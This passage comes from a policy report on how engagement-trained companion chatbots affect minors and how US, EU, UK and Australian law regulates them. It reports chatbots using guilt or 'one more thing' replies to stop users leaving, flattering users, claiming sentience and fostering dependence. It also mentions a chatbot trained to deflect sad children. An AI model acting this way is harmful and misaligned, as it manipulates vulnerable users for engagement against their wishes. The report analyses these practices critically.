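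Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were just being polite, including one who told the chatbot to take care of itself.

Under the simplest version of Chai's continuation label, each of these manipulative replies would count as a success because the user answered it. A reward model fitted to that label would learn to score them higher. But in a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. This gives a company some reason to avoid them if it trains for retention rather than conversation length.

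*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. A message expressing romantic interest predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long, and a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient predicted that it would be at least 50% longer. These are correlations, and users who are already absorbed may both prompt such messages and keep talking. But a reward model trained on engagement learns from correlations, so it would favour these replies whether or not they caused the longer conversations.

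### Do explicit signals still help?

The European Commission wants feeds for minors to give explicit signals priority over engagement signals. Evidence from chatbots shows that this rule can't be applied to them unchanged. A child who rates a volcano film is judging something made for a wide audience. A chatbot writes its reply for one person, and training on ratings adjusts it to produce whatever that sort of person approves of. People who make videos also learn what gets likes, but a chatbot can tailor its replies far more closely and easily.

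Complaints seem to be a more reliable training signal than praise. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Chai gained more from avoiding bad ratings than from pursuing the best ones. But training on complaints can also discourage honesty. In the failed bookings, users marked the chatbot down for telling them the truth.

The timing of a rating also matters. The traveller who gave a thumbs-up for a booking that did not exist would give a different answer at the airport. The fifteen-year-old might regret the furious message by the next morning. Ratings collected a week later would correct both mistakes, though companies would get far fewer of them. They would help less with someone who has come to depend on the chatbot and still approves of it then.

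Instructions are a better explicit signal than ratings. A user who asks for blunt criticism, or asks to stop at ten o'clock, says what they want before the chatbot has had a chance to please them. A developer can build a chatbot to follow such instructions without training it on approval. A goodbye is also an instruction. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the goodbye was the explicit signal and the extra messages were the engagement signal, so a rule that put the explicit signal first would have given the right result.

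The Commission's definition of explicit signals covers both instructions and ratings. A law on chatbots would do better to separate the two, giving weight to users' instructions and treating their ratings of particular replies with more suspicion. This would still leave some cases unresolved, because a teenager can instruct a chatbot to take their side in every argument. Some of the new companion chatbot laws directly restrict flattery or attempts to discourage users from taking breaks, which avoids having to decide which signals show what users want.

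### Do chatbots make young people lonelier?

Many young people use chatbots for company. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed young people in 11 countries and found that over a third had an AI companion. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) reports that most of these users could open up to the chatbot more easily than to some friends or family members.

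In Common Sense Media's 2025 survey of American 13- to 17-year-olds, a much higher share, 72%, had tried a companion at least once. Common Sense Media described companion use as "mainstream teen behavior", as quoted by Fox News. The surveys define companions differently and differ on whether trying one once counts as use, so the gap between 33% and 72% does not show that use has fallen.

In the Gallup study, people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but the researchers say they cannot tell whether lonely people turn to AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. That other factor could be the lack of a trusted adult outside the family, which was strongly associated with having no close friendships of any kind. About 93% of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users are not isolated.

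Respondents who scrolled through short videos when lonely found this about as helpful as others found spending time with friends. But loneliness was lower among respondents with stronger in-person friendships, and not among those with stronger online-only friendships. An activity may feel helpful in the moment without reducing loneliness, and an explicit signal such as a survey question about helpfulness would not reveal the difference.

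Randomised trials are better evidence of cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

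Most of these people used AI mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked other people for help when they didn't have it. A chatbot may therefore increase loneliness by being useful, even if it doesn't flatter or manipulate its users. If so, a student who asks a chatbot about homework instead of a classmate would still miss that conversation, even if the chatbot weren't trained on engagement.

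In a University of British Columbia trial, nearly 300 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI companion or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026). The companion did no better than the journal, and apparently no worse. Earlier work by De Freitas and colleagues found that companions can reduce loneliness, so the evidence on adults is mixed.

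OpenAI and MIT ran a longer trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). People who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomised the type of conversation and whether it used voice or text, not the amount of use, so this finding, like those from the surveys, can't establish that heavier use caused the loneliness or dependence.

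The evidence is even weaker for minors. The surveys include teenagers but cannot establish cause, and these trials were not designed to study them. A fourteen-year-old who is still learning how to make friends might lose more than a university student by using a chatbot as a substitute for friends, or might gain more from having a place to practise.

### What have developers changed for under-18s?

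Several companies have changed their products for minors under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as the times of day it is active. ChatGPT restricts content such as sexual role-play and graphic violence for accounts that appear to belong to minors. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for teenagers to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Under these principles, the models should put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people offline.

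Age prediction relies on records of behaviour, which can also be used in an engagement-based system. A complete ban on collecting these records would make minors harder to identify, but a ban on using them in training would not.

Character.AI went furthest, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Younger users could still make stories and videos with its characters. The ban removes the risk of minors growing attached to a chatbot there, as long as the company can tell who is a minor, but it also removes whatever comfort or practice the conversations gave them.

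Meta said in August 2025 that it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with teenagers, or to have inappropriate romantic conversations with them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it developed a new version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant.

When they announced these changes, none of the three companies said it had removed engagement from its training objectives. OpenAI had come closest in August 2025, when it wrote that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. But it added that it pays attention to whether they come back, which is also an engagement signal. Meta's paper, published two months after the company suspended teenagers' access, still presents engagement as the goal.

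Excluding minors' data from training would not fully solve the problem. A feed follows each child's own clicks, so an operator that ignores those clicks changes what that child sees. But a chatbot's training pools many users' reactions into one model, so a teenager who has never rated a reply can still get flattery that the model learned from adults' ratings.

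## How are existing children's rules applied to chatbots?

Regulators and families have applied existing privacy, consumer protection and product liability laws to chatbots without waiting for legislatures to write chatbot laws. Most of these existing laws predate companion apps. Engagement comes up in many of the cases, but the legal argument is usually about something else, such as age checks or false claims of safety.

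### The FTC's study of companion chatbots

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots: Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

Many of the questions in the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* concern engagement. Each company had to describe what it had done, or planned to do, to make chats longer or more frequent, and disclose any link it had drawn between its revenue and measures of use. For each age group, it had to report the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of minutes spent per day. These figures can reveal heavy users whom an average would hide. If 95 teenagers in 100 spent ten minutes a day with a chatbot and the other five spent four hours, the average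 would be under 22 minutes.

The FTC also wanted the 100 most popular characters ranked by number of users, by chat frequency and by chat length. A character with few users and very long conversations might be encouraging compulsive use, or might be part of a good story. Regulators cannot tell which from chat length alone, for the reasons Kleinberg and colleagues gave. The companies' internal plans may be more useful, because they could show what the designers were trying to achieve.

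The FTC had not published its findings by June 2026. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that he expected to release the report "sometime next year", and that such studies usually take about five years. He wants to understand the market first, then bring cases under established law on deception, unfairness and false advertising. Commissioner Mark Meador has argued that chatbots are "products like any other" and that their makers must obey consumer protection law.

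The FTC Act's ban on unfair practices applies more readily to chatbots that prolong conversations than its ban on deceptive practices, because a company can train a chatbot to do this without lying about it. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. A child who keeps returning without foreseeing the harm has a stronger claim than an adult that the injury was not reasonably avoidable, since an adult can perhaps avoid an app that wastes their evenings by deleting it. The FTC would still have to prove a substantial injury.

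By the end of September 2026, the FTC had gone beyond the study and was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over potential AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

### COPPA and children's conversations

COPPA applies to chatbots as it does to other online services. The main cases involving AI products have been about how companies obtained and kept children's data.

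In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' deletion requests. The FTC said the recordings were a valuable source of children's speech for training Alexa. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that children as young as eight used. It agreed to delete data it had collected without parental consent and to destroy any algorithms derived from that data.

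The Kurbo remedy could be severe for a chatbot company. Developers cannot easily remove a particular set of children's conversations from a trained model, so they might have to retrain it. But the remedy depends on whether the company had consent, regardless of what it trained the model to do.

In a still narrower case from September 2025, Apitor, a Chinese company whose robot toys work with an app, agreed to a $500,000 penalty over its collection of children's location data, according to Mealey's *Chinese Toymaker Settles FTC Claims Of Kids’ Location Data Sharing For $500,000* (2025). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Enforcement Lessons From Disney and Four Other FTC Children’s Privacy Actions* lists chatbot companions among five kinds of service the FTC targeted around that time. The chatbot action appears to be the study, so it should not count as a COPPA case against a companion app.

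General-purpose chatbots make it harder to determine when an operator has actual knowledge that a user is under 13. A video app may have only a false birth year and a list of clips the user watched, but a child may tell a chatbot that they are in fourth grade. If only software processes that message, the company may argue that nobody there knew the child's age. A court would then have to decide whether a company that trained its software to interpret such statements can still claim it lacked actual knowledge.

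The FTC's other chatbot case is difficult to assess. In January 2025 the agency referred a complaint about My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, to the Justice Department. The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025) refers to alleged "risks and harms to young users" and says the investigation grew out of a check on Snap's compliance with a 2014 settlement. The Los Angeles Times' *FTC refers Snap complaint alleging its chatbot harms young users* (2025) reports that the complaint was not public and that two commissioners opposed the referral. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the complaint covered engagement.

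### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to identify which users were children.

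According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states suing OpenAI cite the sycophancy of some models and their imitation of human emotion as signs that the company was trying to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports a similar allegation, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable so that people would trust it and spend more time with it.

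Filing the suits does not prove these allegations. OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o became sycophantic in April 2025 helps the states show that the model flattered users, but it is much weaker evidence that OpenAI wanted flattery in order to lengthen conversations. OpenAI responded to the suits by pointing to parental controls, break reminders and "industry-leading age-specific protections", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It had introduced a set of features called ChatGPT for Teens in August.

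Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that the states rely on ordinary laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices, so they could win without persuading a court that engagement is a bad guide to what children want. If OpenAI said ChatGPT was safe for thirteen-year-olds and it was not, the statement was false no matter how much they enjoyed using it. A victory on that ground would set a precedent for honest advertising but would offer little guidance on how chatbots should be trained.

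The states want penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT operates, and some also want limits on self-improving AI. An order or settlement could restrict features that prolong use even if no court had ruled on those features individually. Newsroom America reports that a similar consumer protection strategy won $942 million from Meta.

A separate class action, filed the day before on behalf of a mother and her two children, concerns OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. It may clarify privacy law more than the states' broader suits because it focuses on that data.

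### Product liability and the families' suits

Families have relied more on product liability, which holds a manufacturer responsible for harm caused by a defective design. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed its app to be addictive and to make children treat the characters as real. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependence.

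In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's case proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app itself rather than ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

Product liability law addresses engagement more directly than consumer protection law does. In many states, a plaintiff can try to show that a safer design was practical. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, the wellbeing app Flourish never responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, which is evidence that a companion app can let people leave. But the plaintiff must also prove that the design caused an injury. This is hard when a teenager was already distressed, and the requirement excludes children who lost only sleep or time.

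Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others. Companion companies have settled five wrongful-death cases (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). The settlements compensate families but do not establish that any design was defective. MLex counted at least 20 wrongful-death cases against AI companies by June 2026, and dozens of private suits against OpenAI alone were pending by October, so a court may eventually rule on whether a design was defective.

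### What happens to the conversations if a company fails?

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and its records of users' conversations became assets it could sell. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats of 2.1 million minors were due for auction on 1 December. The company had disclosed only one bidder, which was set up a day before the company chose it.

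*List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reports that attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. An earlier filing by 40 attorneys general followed an investigation that identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The investigation's result carries more weight than an accusation in a complaint, but it is not a court finding.

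Besides secrets, the records show which replies kept each teenager talking, the same kind of evidence that Chai used to train its reward model. A buyer could in principle use them to train a new companion. COPPA's requirement of separate parental consent for disclosure would not help most of these users, because it covers only children under 13. Their protection comes mainly from the company's promises, state privacy law and the bankruptcy court, which must examine a sale of personal data that would violate the company's privacy policy.

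The bankruptcy also shows that voluntary changes may not outlast a sale, whereas a binding rule would apply to the buyer too. The attorneys general warned that a new owner could reverse Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s.

### Italy's case against Replika

In Europe, the clearest finding against a companion chatbot comes from data protection law. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the American company that makes Replika, to stop using Italian users' data. Replika required only a name, an email address and a gender from new users, and it did not block people even when they explicitly said they were minors.

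The Garante fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data and had not explained its practices adequately. It also found that Luka had no age checks at the time of the 2023 order, although the company claimed to exclude minors. The Garante considered the checks Luka added later deficient, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

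In 2023 the Garante had worried about how an app that promised to improve people's mood would affect users who were still developing or emotionally fragile. But engagement was not one of the grounds for the fine, and the breaches did not depend on how engaging Replika was. The GDPR would have permitted a broader case. The ICO derived its limits on engagement features from the regulation's fairness principle, which the Garante also enforces.

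American campaign groups made dependence a central complaint in a 67-page document they sent the FTC in January 2025. It alleged that Replika's design encouraged emotional dependence and that its marketing was deceptive. Anyone can send the FTC such a complaint, and the agency does not have to act on it.

### Does the DSA cover a private conversation?

The EU's detailed guidance on engagement signals applies to online platforms, and a chatbot is often not one. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and, at their request, disseminates it to the public, meaning a potentially unlimited number of other people. TikTok does this when someone posts a video, but when a teenager tells a chatbot about an argument at home, only the teenager sees the reply.

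Some services only partly resemble platforms. Character.AI's public gallery looks like a platform because users can publish characters there for everyone to try, but the private chats that follow do not. This is awkward for child protection because users mostly just choose a character in the gallery, while any attachment forms in the chats.

The Commission's guidelines deal with chatbots that operators build into platforms. Under points (e) and (f) of paragraph 61, operators should not switch on AI features automatically for minors or encourage minors to use them, and should make them easy to turn off. They should also warn minors that talking to an AI feature differs from talking to a person. These recommendations fit a chatbot such as Snapchat's My AI, but they might not apply at all to a separate companion app, even one with the same model and the same teenage user.

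On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental wellbeing.

The classification was debatable, because ChatGPT writes an answer, whereas a traditional search engine returns a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for a functional reading under which this difference does not matter. That reading is sensible when a user asks ChatGPT which volcanoes are erupting and gets an answer drawn from several websites, but it is less natural when a user asks it to play a boyfriend.

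ChatGPT's designation under the DSA rests on its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that most people use ChatGPT mainly through its chat interface, which does not necessarily search the web. OpenAI must assess risks from the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. The Commission did not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions when it designated the service, so whether the chat function is covered is likely to come up once it begins supervising OpenAI.

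Even a broad reading would leave a gap, because Article 28, the source of the guidelines for minors, applies to online platforms and does not mention search engines. OpenAI must consider risks to a fourteen-year-old, but the search designation does not subject it to the guidelines' recommendation to rank explicit signals above implicit ones, or to Article 28's ban on showing minors advertisements based on profiling. OpenAI has announced advertising in ChatGPT across Europe, and the proposed Digital Fairness Act would close the gap on advertising.

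### The AI Act and vulnerability due to age

The EU's AI Act covers private conversations as well as public ones. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's objective or effect is to materially distort the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

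A regulator would not have to prove that a company intended to exploit children, because an effect is enough. The Commission's non-binding guidance on the article gives examples that resemble engagement training. One is a game that analyses a child's behaviour to deliver unpredictable rewards and encourage compulsive play. Another is a system that simulates emotional responses in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they use it.

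Significant harm is the hardest element of Article 5 to prove. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a reply that promised one more thing delayed people by little more than a minute, which is too short to count as significant harm. A regulator would have to show what happens when a chatbot does this to a child every night, and there is little evidence on minors. Article 5 is therefore better suited to extreme products than to the ordinary practice of training chatbots on return visits.

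### Two British regulators

The ICO's children's code can apply to a service even if it doesn't share information publicly, so a companion app is well within its scope. Its fifth standard could also apply to a chatbot that uses what a child has said to make it harder for the child to leave, because the conversation is the child's personal data.

In its main chatbot case, the ICO examined Snap's risk assessment for My AI but did not decide how long the chatbot could try to keep a child talking. It issued Snap with a preliminary notice in October 2023, after provisionally finding that the company had not adequately assessed My AI's risks before launch, particularly the risks to children aged 13 to 17. Snap then carried out a more thorough assessment. In May 2024 the ICO decided that this assessment complied with the law and closed the case without an enforcement order.

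Ofcom has a scope problem like the European Commission's. It reads the Online Safety Act as covering services that can generate pornography, chatbots that search several websites, and chatbots on services where users can share content with each other, including user-made characters. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks privately to one user and cannot search several websites or generate pornography.

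Where the Act applies to a service on which users share content, the provider's assessment of risks to children must consider features that affect how much children use the service. The Act gives automatic playback as an example, and a chatbot character that begs a child to stay seems to be another such feature. However, the provider must consider how the extra use affects the risk from harmful content, and the Act does not treat the extra use itself as a harm.

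In February 2026 the government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content. Those duties would apply when a chatbot produces child abuse images or encourages suicide, but not when it makes a child feel guilty for going to bed, because such messages are not illegal.

### Australia's codes

Australia covers AI companions in industry codes that are separate from its under-16 rule for social media accounts. eSafety registered the codes in September 2025, and the provisions for companion chatbots took effect in March 2026. A company whose chatbot can produce sexually explicit material, or material that encourages self-harm, suicide or disordered eating, must prevent children from encountering that material, using age checks where the risk is high. The maximum penalty is the same as for breaching the under-16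 rule.

In October 2025 eSafety also required four AI companion companies, including Chai Research, to explain how they were protecting children. The codes would restrict what a Chai character could say to a child about sex or self-harm, but the company could continue rewarding the character for every extra message in a conversation about homework.

### From feeds to conversations

Suppose a fourteen-year-old tells a companion chatbot that it is time for bed, and the chatbot answers that it has one more thing to say. The existing rules differ greatly from one another in how they treat that reply.

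| Rule | Does it cover a separate companion app? | Would it restrict this reply? |
|---|---|---|
| COPPA | Yes, for known users under 13 or an app directed to them | No, because the child is 14 |
| American consumer protection law | Yes | Only if it is part of an unfair or deceptive practice |
| UK children's code | Yes | Possibly, if the app uses the child's data to discourage leaving |
| DSA Article 28 | Usually not | Possibly, if the chatbot were part of a social network |
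| AI Act, Article 5 | Yes | Only if it exploits the child's age and significant harm is likely |
| UK Online Safety Act | Only some apps | Not unless it creates a risk of harmful content |
| Australian codes | Yes, if it can produce the restricted material | No |

Data rules are the easiest to apply to chatbots because they do not depend on what the company does with the chatbot's output. A chat log is personal data, like a viewing history, and is usually more revealing. A regulator can require a company to delete it, keep it out of training or obtain consent before selling it. Rules on default settings also apply well. An operator can leave a chatbot off until a teenager asks for it and stop it from sending messages first, just as the operator of a video app can switch off notifications.

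Age assurance also carries over to chatbots, with the same weaknesses. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticises legislators for copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media rules, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Some Australian children kept their social media accounts by giving a false age, which supports part of this criticism. But parental controls protect only children whose parents use them, and a safeguard designed for teenagers still requires the company to know which users are teenagers.

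Rules about how platforms select content fit chatbots poorly. California's definition of an addictive feed concerns media that users have made or shared, so it does not fit a reply the chatbot writes itself. The European Commission's ranking rule has a similar problem because it is written for operators that must choose which existing video to put first.

Autoplay has no exact equivalent in chatbots, since most wait for the user to answer. But a chatbot can encourage the user to continue by ending every reply with a question or expressing sadness when the user wants to leave. An operator can switch off autoplay without changing any videos, but removing these expressions of sadness requires changing the chatbot's words. A rule against them therefore regulates both the product's design and what it says to children.

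## What do the new companion chatbot laws require?

Several American states have started to regulate what companion chatbots say to minors as well as how they work. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. New York acted first, in 2025, but California has the most detailed rules. Early drafts of California's law described engagement as the problem. The adopted law restricts a chatbot's memory, the time a minor can spend with it and certain things it can say, but does not mention engagement.

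### How engagement dropped out of California's bills

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes an early draft of State Senator Steve Padilla's bill, which required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause protected adults as well as minors. Californian paediatricians supported it because other digital products had long used unpredictable rewards to keep people coming back. The EFF objected that the clause restricted speech and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify this, especially for adults. The wording was also so broad that it could cover a chatbot asking a child a good question about volcanoes, because the question encourages a response.

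Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025 without that clause. The final text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), requires operators who know a user is a minor to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the minor to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064, on the same day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* shows that an earlier version covered chatbots that could foreseeably cause a "harmful ongoing emotional attachment". According to the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), the final version would have kept companion chatbots away from minors if they were foreseeably capable of certain behaviour. This included putting validation of the user's beliefs, preferences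 or desires above factual accuracy or the child's safety. It also included optimising engagement, but only where this overrode the other safeguards.

Industry groups objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet this standard, because what counts as validation depends on context. They asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill might unintentionally keep minors from using chatbots at all, when adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely. The words "not foreseeably capable" made that worry reasonable, because a language model can produce almost anything if a user tries hard enough.

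Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped the measure after other child safety groups criticised it, and legislators built on its framework in SB 1119. The June 2026 draft of the bill, which the Assembly's privacy committee analysed, banned "excessively sycophantic" replies. The draft defined sycophancy as endorsing what a user wants or prefers, with the main aim or result of optimising engagement. Sycophancy counted as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. Industry groups called the definition subjective and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct instead.

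The enacted law requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". A prosecutor can look for this in a transcript, without evidence about the company's goals or the effect on engagement. But the enacted wording covers less than the June draft. If a fifteen-year-old asks whether to send a furious message to a friend, a chatbot might answer, "Yes, send it." That reply validates what the teenager wants, and could have been illegal under the June draft if it was meant to optimise engagement. The enacted law probably doesn't cover it, because it contains no praise.

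### The default settings in Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026 as part of a group of bills. Lecher (2026) describes the bills as protecting children by regulating their internet use, in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

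The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which can include general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Operators determine age mainly from a signal sent by the user's device or app store, which gives an age bracket without revealing the user's identity. An operator may also exclude minors, but must then publicly describe how it determines age.

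GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits minors must give them these default settings:

- The chatbot does not use earlier conversations in later ones.
- The app sends no push notifications.
- A single continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
- The minor spends no more than two hours a day on all of that operator's companion chatbots together.

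Turning off memory bars the chatbot from using past conversations as a signal, though the operator may still keep them. The definition of memory excludes information needed to keep the child safe or "enable user preferences", including educational settings. A chatbot may therefore remember that a child asked for simple French, but may not infer from last week's chats that the child is lonely on Sundays. This resembles the European Commission's distinction between explicit signals and engagement signals, although California's legislators did not present it that way.

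The time limits apply equally to an hour of homework and an hour of romantic role-play with a clingy character. They are also easy to get around. The law does not specify how long a break must last before a new session can start. The daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day.

### Two teenagers, with and without a linked parent

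Only a parent can change these settings, and only through an account linked to the child's. The rules on memory also change at 16. The table shows how they apply to a 15-year-old and a 17-year-old.

| Teenager | Memory | Notifications and time | Who can change the settings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15, no linked parent | Off | No notifications; one hour a session, two hours a day | Nobody |
| 15, linked parent | Off unless the parent turns it on | The same unless the parent changes them | Parent, who can also block access |
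| 17, no linked parent | Can resume saved chats; wider memory only with safeguards | No notifications; one hour a session, two hours a day | Nobody |
| 17, linked parent | As above unless the parent changes it | The same unless the parent changes them | Parent |

The 17-year-old may reopen a saved chat if the operator does not use saved chats to build a lasting profile. The operator may also turn on wider memory by default for this teenager if it has effective safeguards. These must, for example, keep memory from bringing back conversations on risky topics, or rely on technical controls backed by research. The law has no such exception for the 15-year-old, so reopening yesterday's chat seems to count as memory at that age.

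The law puts no upper limit on the time a linked parent can allow, so a 15-year-old with a permissive parent could chat all evening. Parental controls must let a parent block access completely for a child under 16. The law does not require this for a 17-year-old, but a parent who can adjust the daily limit may be able to set it to a few minutes.

Teenagers without a linked parent face the strictest limits, and some have no parent willing or able to link an account. The law also bars parents of emancipated minors from acting as the parent for this purpose. Read literally, this means no one can approve a third hour with a chatbot for an emancipated 17-year-old, even though that teenager can sign a lease.

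Teenagers cannot adjust the settings for themselves at either age. This fits poorly with the UN Convention's idea of evolving capacities, and read literally, the rule would also stop a teenager from choosing a stricter limit. A court is unlikely to punish an operator for letting a 17-year-old set a thirty-minute limit, but the law could have encouraged such limits. Adults in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used limits of this kind to cut their social media use. These limits rely on the user's own considered wishes.

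### What a chatbot may not say

Adam's Law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from behaving in certain ways towards minors. Parents cannot switch these protections off. Besides encouraging self-harm, drug use and violence, the list covers conduct that could make a child more attached to the chatbot or less inclined to leave:

- discouraging the child from taking breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
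- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child
- claiming to understand the child because of a special or unique relationship
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using disproportionate praise or flattery
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going
- discouraging the child from taking health or safety concerns to a suitable adult
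- encouraging the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

This list covers much of what De Freitas and colleagues found when they said goodbye to companion apps. A chatbot that tells a fourteen-year-old it will be lonely tonight is claiming to feel emotion and discouraging a break. The law is less clear about a chatbot that responds to a goodbye by saying it has one more thing to tell the child, a tactic that worked on adults in their experiment. This reply doesn't mention feelings or ask the child to stay, so an operator could argue that it doesn't discourage a break. A prosecutor could answer that the child had announced a break and the chatbot gave them a reason to put it off. The prosecutor has the better argument, particularly if the chatbot does this every night, but an explicit duty to accept a goodbye would have removed the ambiguity.

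The ban on encouraging emotional reliance does not stop a chatbot from being kind. If a child confides that their parents are divorcing, it can listen, respond sympathetically and ask whether there is an aunt or a teacher they could talk to. It should not say that it will always be there when people let the child down. The law also expressly allows age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying. A cautious operator might still train its chatbot to change the subject whenever a child is sad, which would be safer for the company but worse for a child who has nobody else to talk to.

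AB 1064 would have required operators to keep minors away from any chatbot that could foreseeably give harmful replies. Because Adam's Law asks for "reasonable measures," a single harmful reply is not automatically a violation if the operator has tested for the problem and taken sensible steps to prevent it. This standard addresses much of Newsom's objection to the earlier bill.

### Can an operator train on a child's conversations?

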